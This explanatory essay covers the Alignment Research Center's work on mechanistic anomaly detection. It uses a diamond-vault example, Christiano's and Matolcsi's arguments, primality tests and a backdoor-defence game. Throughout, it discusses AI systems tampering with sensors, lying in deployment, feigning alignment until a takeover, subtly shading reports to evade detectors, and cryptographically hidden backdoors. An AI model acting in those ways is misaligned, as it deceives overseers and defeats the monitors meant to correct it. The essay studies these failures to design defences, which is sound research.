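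Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with a single sensor, because nothing marks the point in the chain of causes where the diamond's safety ends and the sensor's operation begins. A second sensor could reveal that point, because we could trace the causes of the camera image and the pressure reading back to where they first meet. They meet at the fact that the diamond is safe if nobody tried to steal it or a defence stopped the thief, but not if somebody tampered with each sensor.

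The detector can look for this shared cause in the correlation between the sensors. They turn on together more often than they would by chance because both respond to the diamond, just as the bits *A* and *B* both copied *S*.

Interference could also turn on both sensors at once. If this was rare enough in training, the detector may leave it out of the explanation. The explanation then fails on a new case where interference turns on both sensors.

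Christiano's refinement has three steps:

1. Treat "the camera and the plate both look right" as the behaviour to explain, and consider every sub-explanation that covers nearly all of it on the trusted set.
2. Keep only those that also explain, on the new input, why the camera looks right and why the plate looks right, each taken separately.
3. Among these, find the one that explains least of the two readings occurring together. If it leaves their agreement unexplained, raise an alarm.

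The second step prevents a false alarm on the clever defence. Without this step, the detector could drop the link from "clever defence" to "diamond safe", which no trusted case needed. The second step makes the detector keep that link, because nothing else explains either sensor reading on the new input. The detector also has to keep the link from the diamond's safety to the correlation between the sensors, because that link explains why they agreed in the trusted cases. Together the two links explain why both sensors look right on the new input, so the detector raises no alarm.

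When somebody has tampered with the sensors, the second step forces the detector to include a link from tampering to the camera and another from tampering to the plate. It can leave out the link from tampering to the correlation between them, because simultaneous tampering was too rare to matter on the trusted set. The remaining links explain each reading but not their agreement, so the detector raises an alarm.

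| New case | Original rule | What explains each reading | Is their agreement explained? | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | No alarm | The diamond is safe | Yes | No alarm |
| A clever defence stops a thief | Alarm | The diamond is safe | Yes | No alarm |
| Somebody tampers with both sensors | Alarm | Tampering with that sensor | No | Alarm |

In the last row, the explanation implies that the camera looks right and that the plate looks right, but not that both do. Xu said an estimator may have to allow this kind of contradiction.

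Xu also showed how the refinement could change which plan the AI chooses. A robber is coming, and the AI can flip any of five levers at a cost of $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor directly, and the fifth turns on the other. If the AI looked for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors, it would spend $2 on the last two levers and let the robber take the diamond. If the plan also has to satisfy the refined rule, the AI should spend $3 on the wall, even if it has never built one before.

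Filan objected that tampering can have a shared cause too. The AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants, which seems to explain both readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting a result doesn't bring it about. The explanation must include how the chosen action affected each sensor, and those two effects are separate. He said he wasn't sure how accurate this was.

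A convincing fake would be a harder test. If a thief leaves behind an object with the look and weight of the diamond, both readings come from that object and nobody has tampered with either sensor. The two histories may then meet at "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate", which is also true of the fake. A third instrument that measured something the thief hadn't copied would help. Christiano expects relationships in the real world to be far richer than those between two sensors, but he had mostly set the refinement aside until he knew more about how explanations would work. He thought the refinement looked plausible for simple explanations, such as those produced by cumulant propagation.

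Some harmless changes affect the sensors themselves. Filan asked about people who watch the camera feeds and so act as sensors too. An AI that kept them healthy or helped them concentrate would change how their reports relate to each other, and almost anything good an AI does might have a similar effect. Xu's fallback was to let people design every improvement to the sensors while the AI protects them. People could also ask the AI for familiar things, such as iron or a strawberry, that appear in front of them for the normal reason. He found it unclear how they could ask for a better camera in this way.

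### How common the false alarms would be

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has written a series of posts on the obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC points readers to them on its blog. In one of his examples, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots, which no trusted case has involved, and they grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety while still counting sensor tampering as unusual.

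Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that a detector relying only on examples would probably flag the nanobots. They disagreed about how strange a harmless case has to be to trigger a false alarm. Matolcsi suspected that a robber using a slightly different type of drill would be enough, which would make false alarms constant. Others expected them only in more outlandish situations. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

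EleutherAI's *MAD research update* provides some experimental evidence about mild changes. It describes detectors trained only on easy examples and tested on hard ones, and a simple technique still gave strong results. But a harder question of a familiar kind resembles the new drill more than the nanobots, and a model may well answer it with the same mechanism it used for the easy ones.

In much of its theoretical work, ARC avoided the question by assuming that a slow, trusted model already exists. Developers train a faster model to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model departs from what the slow one would have done. A strange but harmless response then doesn't count as an anomaly, because the slow model would give it too. The detector has to flag departures in about the time the fast model takes to run, so it can't run the slow model and compare.

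Matolcsi doubts that this assumption helps much. The vague plan was to match parts of the fast model with parts of the slow one that play the same role, but the two models may have little in common. His extreme example compares a strong chess network with a search through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, yet he can't imagine how the network's activations would correspond to steps in the search. If no such matching is possible, researchers have to return to judging anomalies from examples.

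### Tampering that is only half finished

ARC aims for methods that work even in the worst case, so it needs a way to handle the nanobot case, however rare it is. The proposal Matolcsi describes depends on what happens if the AI carries out only part of its plan.

The detector would use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and would reject the plan if any selection made the cameras disagree. Suppose an honest plan is to lock the vault and post a guard. If the AI skips the lock, a robber may take the diamond, but then every camera will show an empty pedestal, so the cameras still agree. Now suppose a dishonest plan lets a robber take the diamond and plays old footage through two cameras. If the AI tampers with only one of them, that camera will show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal, so the detector would reject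 the plan.

Like the two-sensor refinement, which Matolcsi regards as its precursor, this check relies on the need to tamper with each sensor separately. It doesn't depend on whether the AI has used a defence before. If half a swarm of friendly nanobots failed to save the diamond, all the cameras would still record the loss.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but raises four objections. The most basic is that nobody knows how to do it, and its connection to explanations seems tenuous. If the plan were in English, a developer could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again without any theory of explanation. People can't read the actual plans, but he still expects crude deletions to expose some tampering. He supports experiments of this kind, as well as adding noise to a model's activations to see whether signs of deception emerge. A good explanation was supposed to provide a more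 principled way to delete parts of a plan, or parts of the reasons it works, but as far as he knows, nobody at ARC has worked out how.

Matolcsi's account predates much of what ARC now considers central, according to ARC's 2026 overview. Yet the researcher who wrote the overview can't "even begin to articulate how MAD would work" and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

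Another objection is that there are too many selections of steps to check, about 10³⁰ for a plan with a hundred steps. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because he expects an efficient search to be possible. Leaving out one step at a time takes only a hundred tests, and it would expose a plan that uses a single step to tamper with each camera. It would miss a plan that has two steps for each camera, either of which is enough to tamper with it. Leaving out every pair of steps would catch that plan with 4,950 more tests, but an AI could add more backups.

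His third objection concerns tampering that the AI delegates, for example by paying a gang to fool the cameras or building another AI to do it. If the payment is a single action, removing it from the plan means that nobody tampers, so the cameras agree. The natural fix is to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. An explanation might contain "the gang will tamper with the first camera" and "the gang will tamper with the second camera", and removing either would make the predicted pictures disagree. But the predictor might use the gang's skill and purpose to predict that the gang will succeed, without modeling what it will do to each camera. The explanation would then have no separate parts to remove, which is also the problem behind Filan's objection about what the AI wants.

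It is also unclear what deleting part of an explanation would do in an honest case. The diamond stays on its pedestal partly because gravity is constant, and Matolcsi doesn't know whether the predicted pictures would still agree if someone removed that fact from the explanation. If they didn't, the check would reject honest plans too.

Matolcsi's last objection is that the robber may tamper too. A robber might intend to take the diamond and play old footage through both cameras, while the AI plans to protect the diamond and both cameras. If we leave out the steps that protect the diamond and the second camera, the robber takes the diamond, the first camera shows an empty pedestal, and the second shows the old footage. The cameras disagree, so the detector rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. He considers it somewhat serious, but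 less worrying than the lack of any method for carrying out the check.

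## Harmful behaviour that comes from the usual mechanism

If a model acts against its operators through the same mechanism that made it behave well on the trusted set, the detector gives no warning. This is worse than flagging too many cases, because a detector that does so still shows operators the dangerous ones.

Matolcsi raises the possibility that harmful behaviour comes from a model's usual mechanism in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, one of his posts on ARC's plans. As he describes it, a deceptively aligned model always takes whatever action is useful at the moment for gaining power in the long term. It helps during training and one day attacks, seemingly for the same usual reason. An overseer who defines "the usual reason" broadly enough to cover both will miss the attack, but a narrow definition may cause false alarms whenever something unfamiliar happens. Matolcsi accepts that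 some definition in between might work, but he never really understood why ARC believes there has to be one.

The researcher Oliver Daniels-Koch has made a similar objection, that mechanistic anomaly detection seems to assume the model's motives are good to begin with. A misaligned model can behave exactly like an aligned one on the trusted set while acting from bad motives, and it can act from the same motives later. A detector that handled new situations properly would have to allow new responses to them, and it might then let a takeover through as one of them.

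Daniels-Koch later decided that his framing of the problem was somewhat confused, and he now preferred to think of two stages. Researchers would first build a detector that flags every abnormal reason, including betrayal, and then reduce the false alarms by checking where the causes of different sensor readings meet. But that check only examines sensors that show a safe diamond. Matolcsi points out that a model that knows nobody is constantly overseeing it can steal the diamond without tampering with the cameras, so the first stage would have to catch an open theft alone.

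### A decision that stays fixed

Christiano replies, in the post for the Alignment Research Center, with the distinction he drew for the paperclip-maximising predictor. The model's outputs in training vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas in a betrayal they vary with its strategy.

A small invented model makes this exact. Asked whether the diamond is safe, it answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Let *b* be its belief. Let *d* be 1 if the model judges that lying would serve its goal, and 0 otherwise. Let *s* be the answer it gives when it lies. Then its answer is

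*y* = (1 − *d*)*b* + *ds*.

Suppose the diamond is safe in half of the trusted cases and lying never benefits the model in any of them. Then *d* is always 0, *y* equals *b*, and the model's belief accounts for all the variation in its answers. In deployment, a robber takes the diamond and the model judges that it should cover for him. Now *b* = 0, *d* = 1 and *s* = 1, so the model answers yes. The detector can hold *d* at 0, because that changes nothing on the trusted set. It then predicts that the model will answer no, and the mismatch raises an alarm.

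The model considered lying in every trusted case, so its strategic thinking is not new. The alarm goes off because that thinking reaches a different conclusion. A fuller explanation that includes *d* would also cover the lie, but one sub-explanation that fails on the new case is enough for an alarm. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano also gave the example of a model whose answers are coherent. In training, the answers fit together because the world they describe does. In a betrayal, the model makes them fit together to avoid looking incoherent.

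This reply needs something like *d* to exist inside the network, and it may not. According to *Deep Deceptiveness*, "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". An AI system deceives its operators because deceiving them would in fact help it reach its objectives, and ordinary reasoning about how to reach an objective can lead it to that fact. *Truth and Advantage* lists three ways to keep an AI from deceiving people: make it false that deception is useful to the AI, stop the AI from noticing that it is useful, or stop the AI from taking advantage of it. It argues that the first is as hard as the whole alignment problem, and that the second is hard because truths are closely connected to one another.

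Suppose a system drafts many reports and submits the one it predicts its readers will approve. The draft it chooses is always accurate in training, but in deployment the same process of drafting, scoring and choosing selects a misleading one. If the system never represents whether a draft is honest, the detector has no *d* to hold fixed. The overseer might still catch the change by monitoring the predicted approval instead of the choice of draft, since readers would approve the misleading report for a different reason. The readers then play the same role as the cameras in the vault, which makes this a sensor tampering problem.

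A predictor without any goals could fail in a related way. In the same comments, Ramana Kumar suggested that its version of object permanence might be a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the training cases but fails elsewhere. The usual explanation could then still cover the reassuring footage after the diamond had gone. Vikrant Varma added that a sufficiently intelligent robber could exploit the difference. Christiano didn't think this could happen, but wanted to see a concrete case, starting with what happens in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed. He was much less worried about a predictor that is wrong about what the cameras will show, because developers can retrain it on the new data.

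### One model described at three levels

In the interview with Xu, Filan imagined a model that forms the same plan every day, which is to play nice at first and take over on day 50. The model then checks the date and does what the plan lists for that day, so the takeover is part of its thinking from the first day. The description "does what the plan lists for today" fits day 50 as well as day 3, whereas "plays nice" fits only the days before the takeover. Xu's rule of being suspicious whenever a constant changes would catch day 50, because the plan listed the same action for every earlier day.

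Filan was not fully satisfied. He compared the model to a person who learns chess after playing other board games. At a very high level, that person reasons about chess in the same way as about the earlier games, and an overseer might want a detector to accept a model that does the same. But at that level, a scheming model that is waiting until it can take over is also doing the same thing all along. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

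In the vault model above, whether a mechanism counts as the usual one depends on the level at which it is described. If the trusted cases involved only familiar defences, every description in the table is true of each of those cases.

| Description of the usual mechanism | A familiar lock keeps the diamond safe | A new kind of defence keeps it safe | A robber takes it and the model lies |
|---|---|---|---|
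| Gives whichever answer serves its goal | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Reports its belief about the diamond | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Reports a belief that rests on familiar defences | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Only the middle description gives the verdicts the owner wants. We can pick it out easily here because we already know to look for lying. If the overseer also needs to know which fault to look for, the method depends on a view of what counts as bad cognition, which it was supposed to do without.

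### What could fix the level

One possible rule requires explanations to be detailed. Christiano told Kumar that a heuristic argument can't consist of the bare claim that a predictor works. It has to show which activations are correlated, how, and why the predictions follow. That excludes the bare sentence "gives whichever answer serves its goal", but a detailed version might exist. If the network calculates how much each answer would contribute to its goal and gives the one with the higher score, an explanation can trace that calculation neuron by neuron. It would cover both the truth in training and the lie in deployment, because the same calculation produces both.

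Another option is to prefer the shortest explanation, with length measured as in Hilton's surprise accounting. This would probably select different levels of explanation in different networks. If one network has a circuit that reports beliefs and a switch that can override it, "reports its belief" could be the shortest account of the trusted cases. If another passes every answer through a single goal-scoring circuit, the shortest account of why its weights produce honest answers might be that honesty scores highest. The detector would catch only the first network, even though both could be equally dangerous.

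Xu suggested asking why the AI thinks an action is good. Filan replied that the overseer would then have to know which part of the network evaluates actions, and that finding it sounds much like working out the network's mechanisms in the first place. The suggestion fits a system that rates actions by what the cameras will show. But a schemer rates them by its own goal, so at that level it has the same reason for every action.

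Christiano's rule for sub-explanations comes closest to settling the matter. It always lets the detector use the narrowest description that the trusted set allows, which is enough to catch the lie in the table without anyone deciding that lying is bad. The same rule also makes the detector choose the bottom row over the middle one and flag the new defence.

Christiano accepts these alarms for deceptive alignment because people can review the unfamiliar cases. One answer to Matolcsi's dilemma is therefore to choose the narrow definition and tolerate the alarms. Whether operators could do so depends on how often the alarms occur, and Matolcsi expects them constantly. This answer also depends on *d* being constant in training.

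### Small betrayals in the trusted set

Matolcsi thinks a deceptive model may already commit small, invisible acts of subversion during training, in which case its later attack would not be fully unprecedented. He doubts that anyone can collect a training set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour.

Varma described a more deliberate version in the comments. A model might have read the Alignment Research Center's post about anomaly detection, and its deceptive reasoning might therefore influence how its outputs vary during training, which would make that reasoning part of the normal explanation. Christiano wasn't sure he fully understood the example, and his reply addressed a model that always decides to tell the truth. The reply doesn't cover a model whose strategy affects its answers by a different amount each time.

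The effect need not be large. Suppose that the vault model reports a probability that the diamond is safe. In half of the trusted cases it believes 0.2 and in the other half 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.09. The model also shades each report up or down by 0.03, whichever better serves its goal, and the direction is unrelated to its belief. Shading adds a variance of 0.0009, so it contributes

0.0009 / 0.0909 ≈ 0.0099,

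or about 1 per cent of the total. An auditor who opens the vault and finds the diamond there has no reason to object to a report of 0.83 instead of 0.80.

If ε is 0.001, the detector has to keep the link from the model's strategy to its reports, because dropping it would leave too much of the trusted behaviour unexplained. Suppose a robber then takes the diamond. The model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the diamond still being there, but adds 0.6 and reports 0.8. The link accounts for the whole increase, so there is no alarm, even though the increase is twenty times larger than any in training. If ε is 0.01, the detector can drop the link. It then predicts a report of 0.2, so the actual report of 0.8 raises an alarm.

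The overseer has no obvious way to know that 0.01 is the right value of ε. The audits described earlier rely on auditors recognising a bad case when they see one, but here every trusted report looks acceptable, and the misconduct is a slight correlation with a goal that nobody knows about. Choosing a large ε as a precaution would bring back the false alarms on rare honest mechanisms.

The detector could instead flag the shading for its size. That would be ordinary outlier detection applied to an internal quantity, and it would also flag Xu's harmless model, which uses the same algorithm as before to add larger numbers.

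### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often studied a simpler problem, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation, where these disputes don't arise. An anomaly in this problem is any case in which a fast model, U, departs from what a slow trusted model, T, would have done. T writes out long chains of thought before answering, while U might be a schemer that gives good answers only until it detects that it is in deployment. The detector has to run about as fast as U.

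Matolcsi's simplest version allows only two answers to each question, so that training can plausibly make U agree with T almost always. Both U and the detector may make occasional mistakes. The aim is a detector that raises few false alarms and is very likely to flag when U acts against its operators.

Under this definition, the level of description no longer matters. A lie by U is an anomaly because T would have told the truth. U's motive, and how long U has had it, make no difference. Small subversive acts in training are also anomalies if they make U's answers differ from T's, and developers can look for them by running T on the training cases.

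In principle the detector could succeed without running T. U has learned to solve the same problems, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U, and the detector only has to be as capable as U to use it. If there are only two possible answers, operators with a perfect detector could reverse U's answer whenever it was flagged and get T's answer at roughly U's speed.

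When many answers are possible, they could run T on the flagged cases. If T takes a thousand times as much computation as U and the detector flags one case in a thousand, this adds, on average, only as much computation per case as a second run of U.

This approach assumes that T exists, but in the hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge, nobody has a trusted source of answers, fast or slow. Matolcsi understands that ARC sees safe distillation as a problem it must be able to solve on the way to general anomaly detection. ARC's 2026 overview has a related gap. It lists, among the ingredients for aligning a powerful AI, a well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores the model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. The researcher who wrote the overview considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

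Safe distillation also assumes that each question has only one safe answer. Two plans might protect the diamond equally well, and U might choose the one that T didn't. ARC's more general version replaces T with a slow but reliable catastrophe detector, which checks whether an output would be disastrous. Researchers then look for a fast detector that gives the same results. If there is only one safe answer, the slow detector can run T and compare its answer with the output being checked.

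### Chess by search and chess by intuition

T determines what the detector should find, but Matolcsi never understood how the detector was supposed to use it. He thinks that matching parts of U with parts of T is hopeless in the worst case, and gives the example of a chess network, U, and an exhaustive search, T. The search is minimax, which examines every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game and assumes that each side always chooses its best move. Its running time grows exponentially with the length of the game. With thirty legal moves in each position, looking only ten moves ahead (five for each side) leads to about 590 trillion positions. The network chooses its move without searching nearly that many.

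Suppose that U starts to lose on purpose. A detector that relied on matching would need parts of U that correspond to branches of T's search. A detector that ignored T might do better. U probably estimates how strong each move is, so the detector could flag any game in which U plays a move with a low estimate. But somebody would have to find that estimate inside U and check that it measures strength at chess rather than usefulness to U's goal, because a schemer that throws a game still plays the move that best serves its goal. This is the same choice as the one between the top two rows of the table, and comparing U with T doesn't help to make it.

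Matolcsi is almost as pessimistic about more realistic pairs of models. If U answers in a single pass through its network while T reasons at length in words, it is unclear how to match U's computation with T's reasoning. If the models can also search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what those sources contain, which no precise mathematical statement about the two networks would capture.

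ARC's overview partly answers the last difficulty. It allows researchers to learn about the outside world from samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. This is allowed because training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world that way. An explanation could therefore take the contents of the web as an observed fact while deriving U's behaviour from its weights. It would still need some way to connect U's computation with T's.

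## Whether different mechanisms can be told apart efficiently

Even if every harmful behaviour has its own mechanism, a monitor can use this only if some program can recognise the mechanism in a reasonable time. In 2022, ARC's "plan A" was to show that such a program always exists, based on the conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano guessed that there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

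The conjecture concerns a function *f* that can output 1 for either of two reasons. A discriminator is a program that takes an input on which *f* outputs 1 and reports which reason applies. If *f* is *A* OR *B* and the formula is readable, the discriminator only has to evaluate *A* and *B*.

In one of Christiano's less obvious examples, *f* outputs 1 when the determinant of a grid of numbers is 0. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. With rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), it is 0 because both products contain a zero. With rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), it is 0 because two nonzero products happen to cancel. Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculating the determinant distinguishes the two cases. The first determinant stays at 0 whatever the numbers are, while the second almost certainly changes. With rows (2, 3) and (5, 7), for instance, it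 becomes 14 − 15 = −1. The same test works on grids with far too many products to list.

Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known discriminator, but this reassured him only somewhat. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and the physics of complicated systems as well as for neural networks, and he thought such a broad claim was probably false. Also, without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms", people can always dismiss an apparent counterexample by deciding that its mechanisms aren't distinct.

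### A primality test with two ways to pass

Christiano's hardest case is the Fermat primality test, a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. The test picks a random number *a* below *n* and passes *n* if *a*ⁿ leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes pass for every *a*, and most other numbers soon fail. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

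It passes because of a fact about primes. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. (If one of the primes does divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave a remainder of 0.) Since *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 or 17, they also do when divided by the product of these primes, 561, so 561 passes.

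A prime passes for a much simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so the only exponent to check is *n* − 1, which divides *n* − 1. For 561, three divisions must leave no remainder. Such coincidences are rare. There are 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. Somebody who ran the test on random numbers could reasonably use the concept of a prime to explain nearly every pass.

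If an AI searches for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes, it may well find a Carmichael number instead of a prime. An extreme example is the property "greater than 3 and divisible by 3". No prime has this property, so any number the search finds will be a composite that passes the test, such as 561.

In the vault example, the test corresponds to a predictor of the camera footage. Primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe, and Carmichael numbers to plans that fool the cameras. The predictor runs the same calculation on both kinds of plan without determining which kind it has. A search for good-looking plans could then select tampering even though nothing in the predictor represents the diamond as gone. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird but still considers it a failure that should be avoided, because an AI that disempowers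 people without "knowing" it does just as much damage.

### A better test, and how to get to it

A stronger test, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that 561 is composite by repeatedly halving the exponent. It starts with 2⁵⁶⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it also leaves 1.

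This can't happen for a prime. If *y*² leaves a remainder of 1, then *n* divides (*y* − 1)(*y* + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so *y* can only be 1 or −1. For 561, the factors are 66 and 68. Their product is 8 × 561, but 561 divides neither, because its prime factors 3 and 11 divide 66 while its other prime factor, 17, divides 68.

So primes and Carmichael numbers are not a counterexample to the conjecture, but nobody knows a general procedure for deriving the Rabin–Miller test from the Fermat test. The two tests look similar in hindsight, yet nothing in the Fermat test indicates that one should check square roots of 1. People had the weaker test for a long time before anyone found an efficient replacement in the 1970s. An automatic procedure would have had to rediscover that replacement without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls a tall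 order.

He is a little more hopeful about a test known as AKS, which adds an unknown *X*. If *n* is prime, then

(*a* + *X*)ⁿ = *a* + *X*ⁿ

when we keep only remainders after division by *n*, because *n* divides every coefficient in between. For 561, the coefficient of *X*³ includes the factor 187 × 280 × 559, which isn't divisible by 3, so the equation fails. (A practical version sets *X*ʳ to 1 for some small *r*, so that the polynomial never has more than *r* terms.) Setting *X* to 0 gives the Fermat test back. It might therefore be possible to describe the improvement as a short instruction about which part of the Fermat test to alter. If the instruction were shorter than the Fermat test itself, a training process that could find the test could plausibly find the instruction too. Even that wouldn't be decisive, since gradient descent may find one short thing much more easily than another.

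### Existing and being findable

In a comment in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton distinguished the claim that an efficient discriminator exists for a given model from the claim that an efficient algorithm can produce that discriminator from the model. He pointed out that a monitor needs the algorithm, and that in the primality example we have a discriminator but no such algorithm. He doubted that discriminators exist for every function, but thought one must exist for sensor tampering if there is to be any chance of aligning a system capable of it.

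Christiano agreed with most of this but added that the claim about an algorithm is implausible if taken literally. Suppose somebody scrambles the code for *A* OR *B* so thoroughly that nobody can read it. A discriminator exists, because a program that contains the key can unscramble the code and evaluate *A* and *B*, but finding the key from the scrambled code may be infeasible. Christiano argued that whatever produced the scrambled code had to choose a key, so finding the key should be no harder than finding the code. He would therefore give the algorithm extra advice, provided the advice is no harder to learn than the model.

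Another reader objected that the Fermat example concerns capability and has little to do with alignment. The reader argued that an AI trained without any Carmichael numbers lacks the data to notice them, just as it would lack data on an unknown physical force that interferes with cameras. The remedy in both cases would be to catch an example and train on it. Christiano replied that he isn't worried about forces the AI can't predict, because it would have no reason to choose plans that exploit them. He is worried about an AI that correctly predicts that the tampered cameras will look fine, using the same rules it learned from honest cases. Similarly, an AI can run the Fermat test on any number, so it can search until it finds one that passes.

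The reader answered that the only remedy then is to find a way to distinguish the cases, which is a tautology. Christiano thought researchers could do more. His one example was "lame" and felt very unlike sensor tampering, so they could look for other examples and see whether tampering could ever work that way. By the end, both considered such a predictor bizarre and hoped to prove that it can't occur.

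### If the conjecture is false

Indistinguishable mechanisms would also be a problem for approaches other than anomaly detection. If no efficient program can compute the honest answer, training a reporter to give it can't succeed, however well the training rewards honesty. Interpretability has the same limit, since a researcher who understood every step of the Fermat test would still need another test to recognise 561 as composite. Christiano therefore also considered what else might distinguish tampering from honest protection.

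The simplest fallback is to make tampering harder than the task itself, by using many overlapping sensors and having AI systems help look for weaknesses in them. One reader proposed a security tag inside the diamond that continuously proves, through the camera, that it holds a secret key. To fake the footage, an AI would have to steal the diamond and extract the key between two frames. Besides the earlier worry about protecting the diamond from the system that guards it, Christiano is also concerned that an AI could take over the server where the readings are stored. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset on that server, the AI could alter every reading, however good the cameras are.

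A less demanding version only makes the sensors too hard to fool by accident. Random plans would then almost never tamper with them, so a dangerous system would need a part that proposes tampering plans unusually often. That part might have to represent the difference between tampering and honest protection even if the predictor doesn't. The argument has a gap, because the proposer might also find successful plans without representing that difference. But the primality example doesn't carry over easily to proposers, and Christiano took this as a sign that this could be a different kind of problem.

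His last fallback, which he describes as vaguer, is to define precisely what it means for an AI to "know what is going on", then check whether it does. The fact that a number is prime has little internal structure, whereas a theft involves a thief, a route and a time. If an AI models events in that kind of detail, it may be possible to show that cases like primality can't arise, and developers could monitor whether the AI keeps modeling events that way. They could also track how hard it is to get honest answers from the AI, and treat growing difficulty as a warning.

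### Backdoors as a game

The conjecture still has no exact statement, but a narrower question about backdoors does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game over a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
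2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger but may differ on at most a share *r* of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has the function's complete description and must decide which it is.

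The defender judges a particular input because detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model can be infeasible. In 2022, cryptographers showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect from the finished model alone.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, and only after the attacker has committed to *f*. Otherwise the attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call one of them the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on one input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that outputs 1 there and make *f*\* by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one input, along with some other input to judge, and could only guess which function it had.

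With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how rich the class is, as measured by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with near certainty if *r* is much smaller than 1/*d*, but not otherwise. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15*dr*, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)*r*/2, though guessing always wins half the time. If *d* is 1,000 and *r* is one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time. If *r* is one in a thousand, the upper limit falls to about 50 per cent.

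The defender wins by relearning the function. It evaluates the given function on about 1/(5*r) random inputs and uses the results to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Because the original and backdoored functions differ on at most a fraction r of inputs, the sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input where they differ, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote contradicts the given function's actual answer.

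This takes exponential time in general. It becomes efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't true, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. A class of functions that read off different parts of the table can't be learned quickly, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find an *f*\* that resembles *f*, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. Christiano and colleagues also give a less trivial variant in which the attacker can always add an exception for one input, but the exception is visible in the function's description.

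### Hiding the trigger with cryptography

For circuits in general, an efficient defender loses. The proof assumes standard cryptography, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes from the key whatever is needed to compute the answer on the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer, and obfuscates the result.

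To see why the defender can't detect this, imagine an intermediate version with the correct answer hardcoded. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Changing the hardcoded answer to the wrong one makes no noticeable difference either, because the correct answer looks random without the full key. Although the original and backdoored circuits disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ, a defender with limited time does only negligibly better than guessing at telling them apart.

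These are distinct mechanisms by any ordinary standard, since one answer comes from a calculation and the other from an inserted line. The result is consistent with the existence of a discriminator, because anyone with the full key could compute the original answer on the trigger and see that the circuit gives the opposite one. But the theorem rules out finding such a discriminator efficiently from the finished circuit, which supports Christiano's view that the search needs some kind of advice.

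### A defence that reads the mechanism

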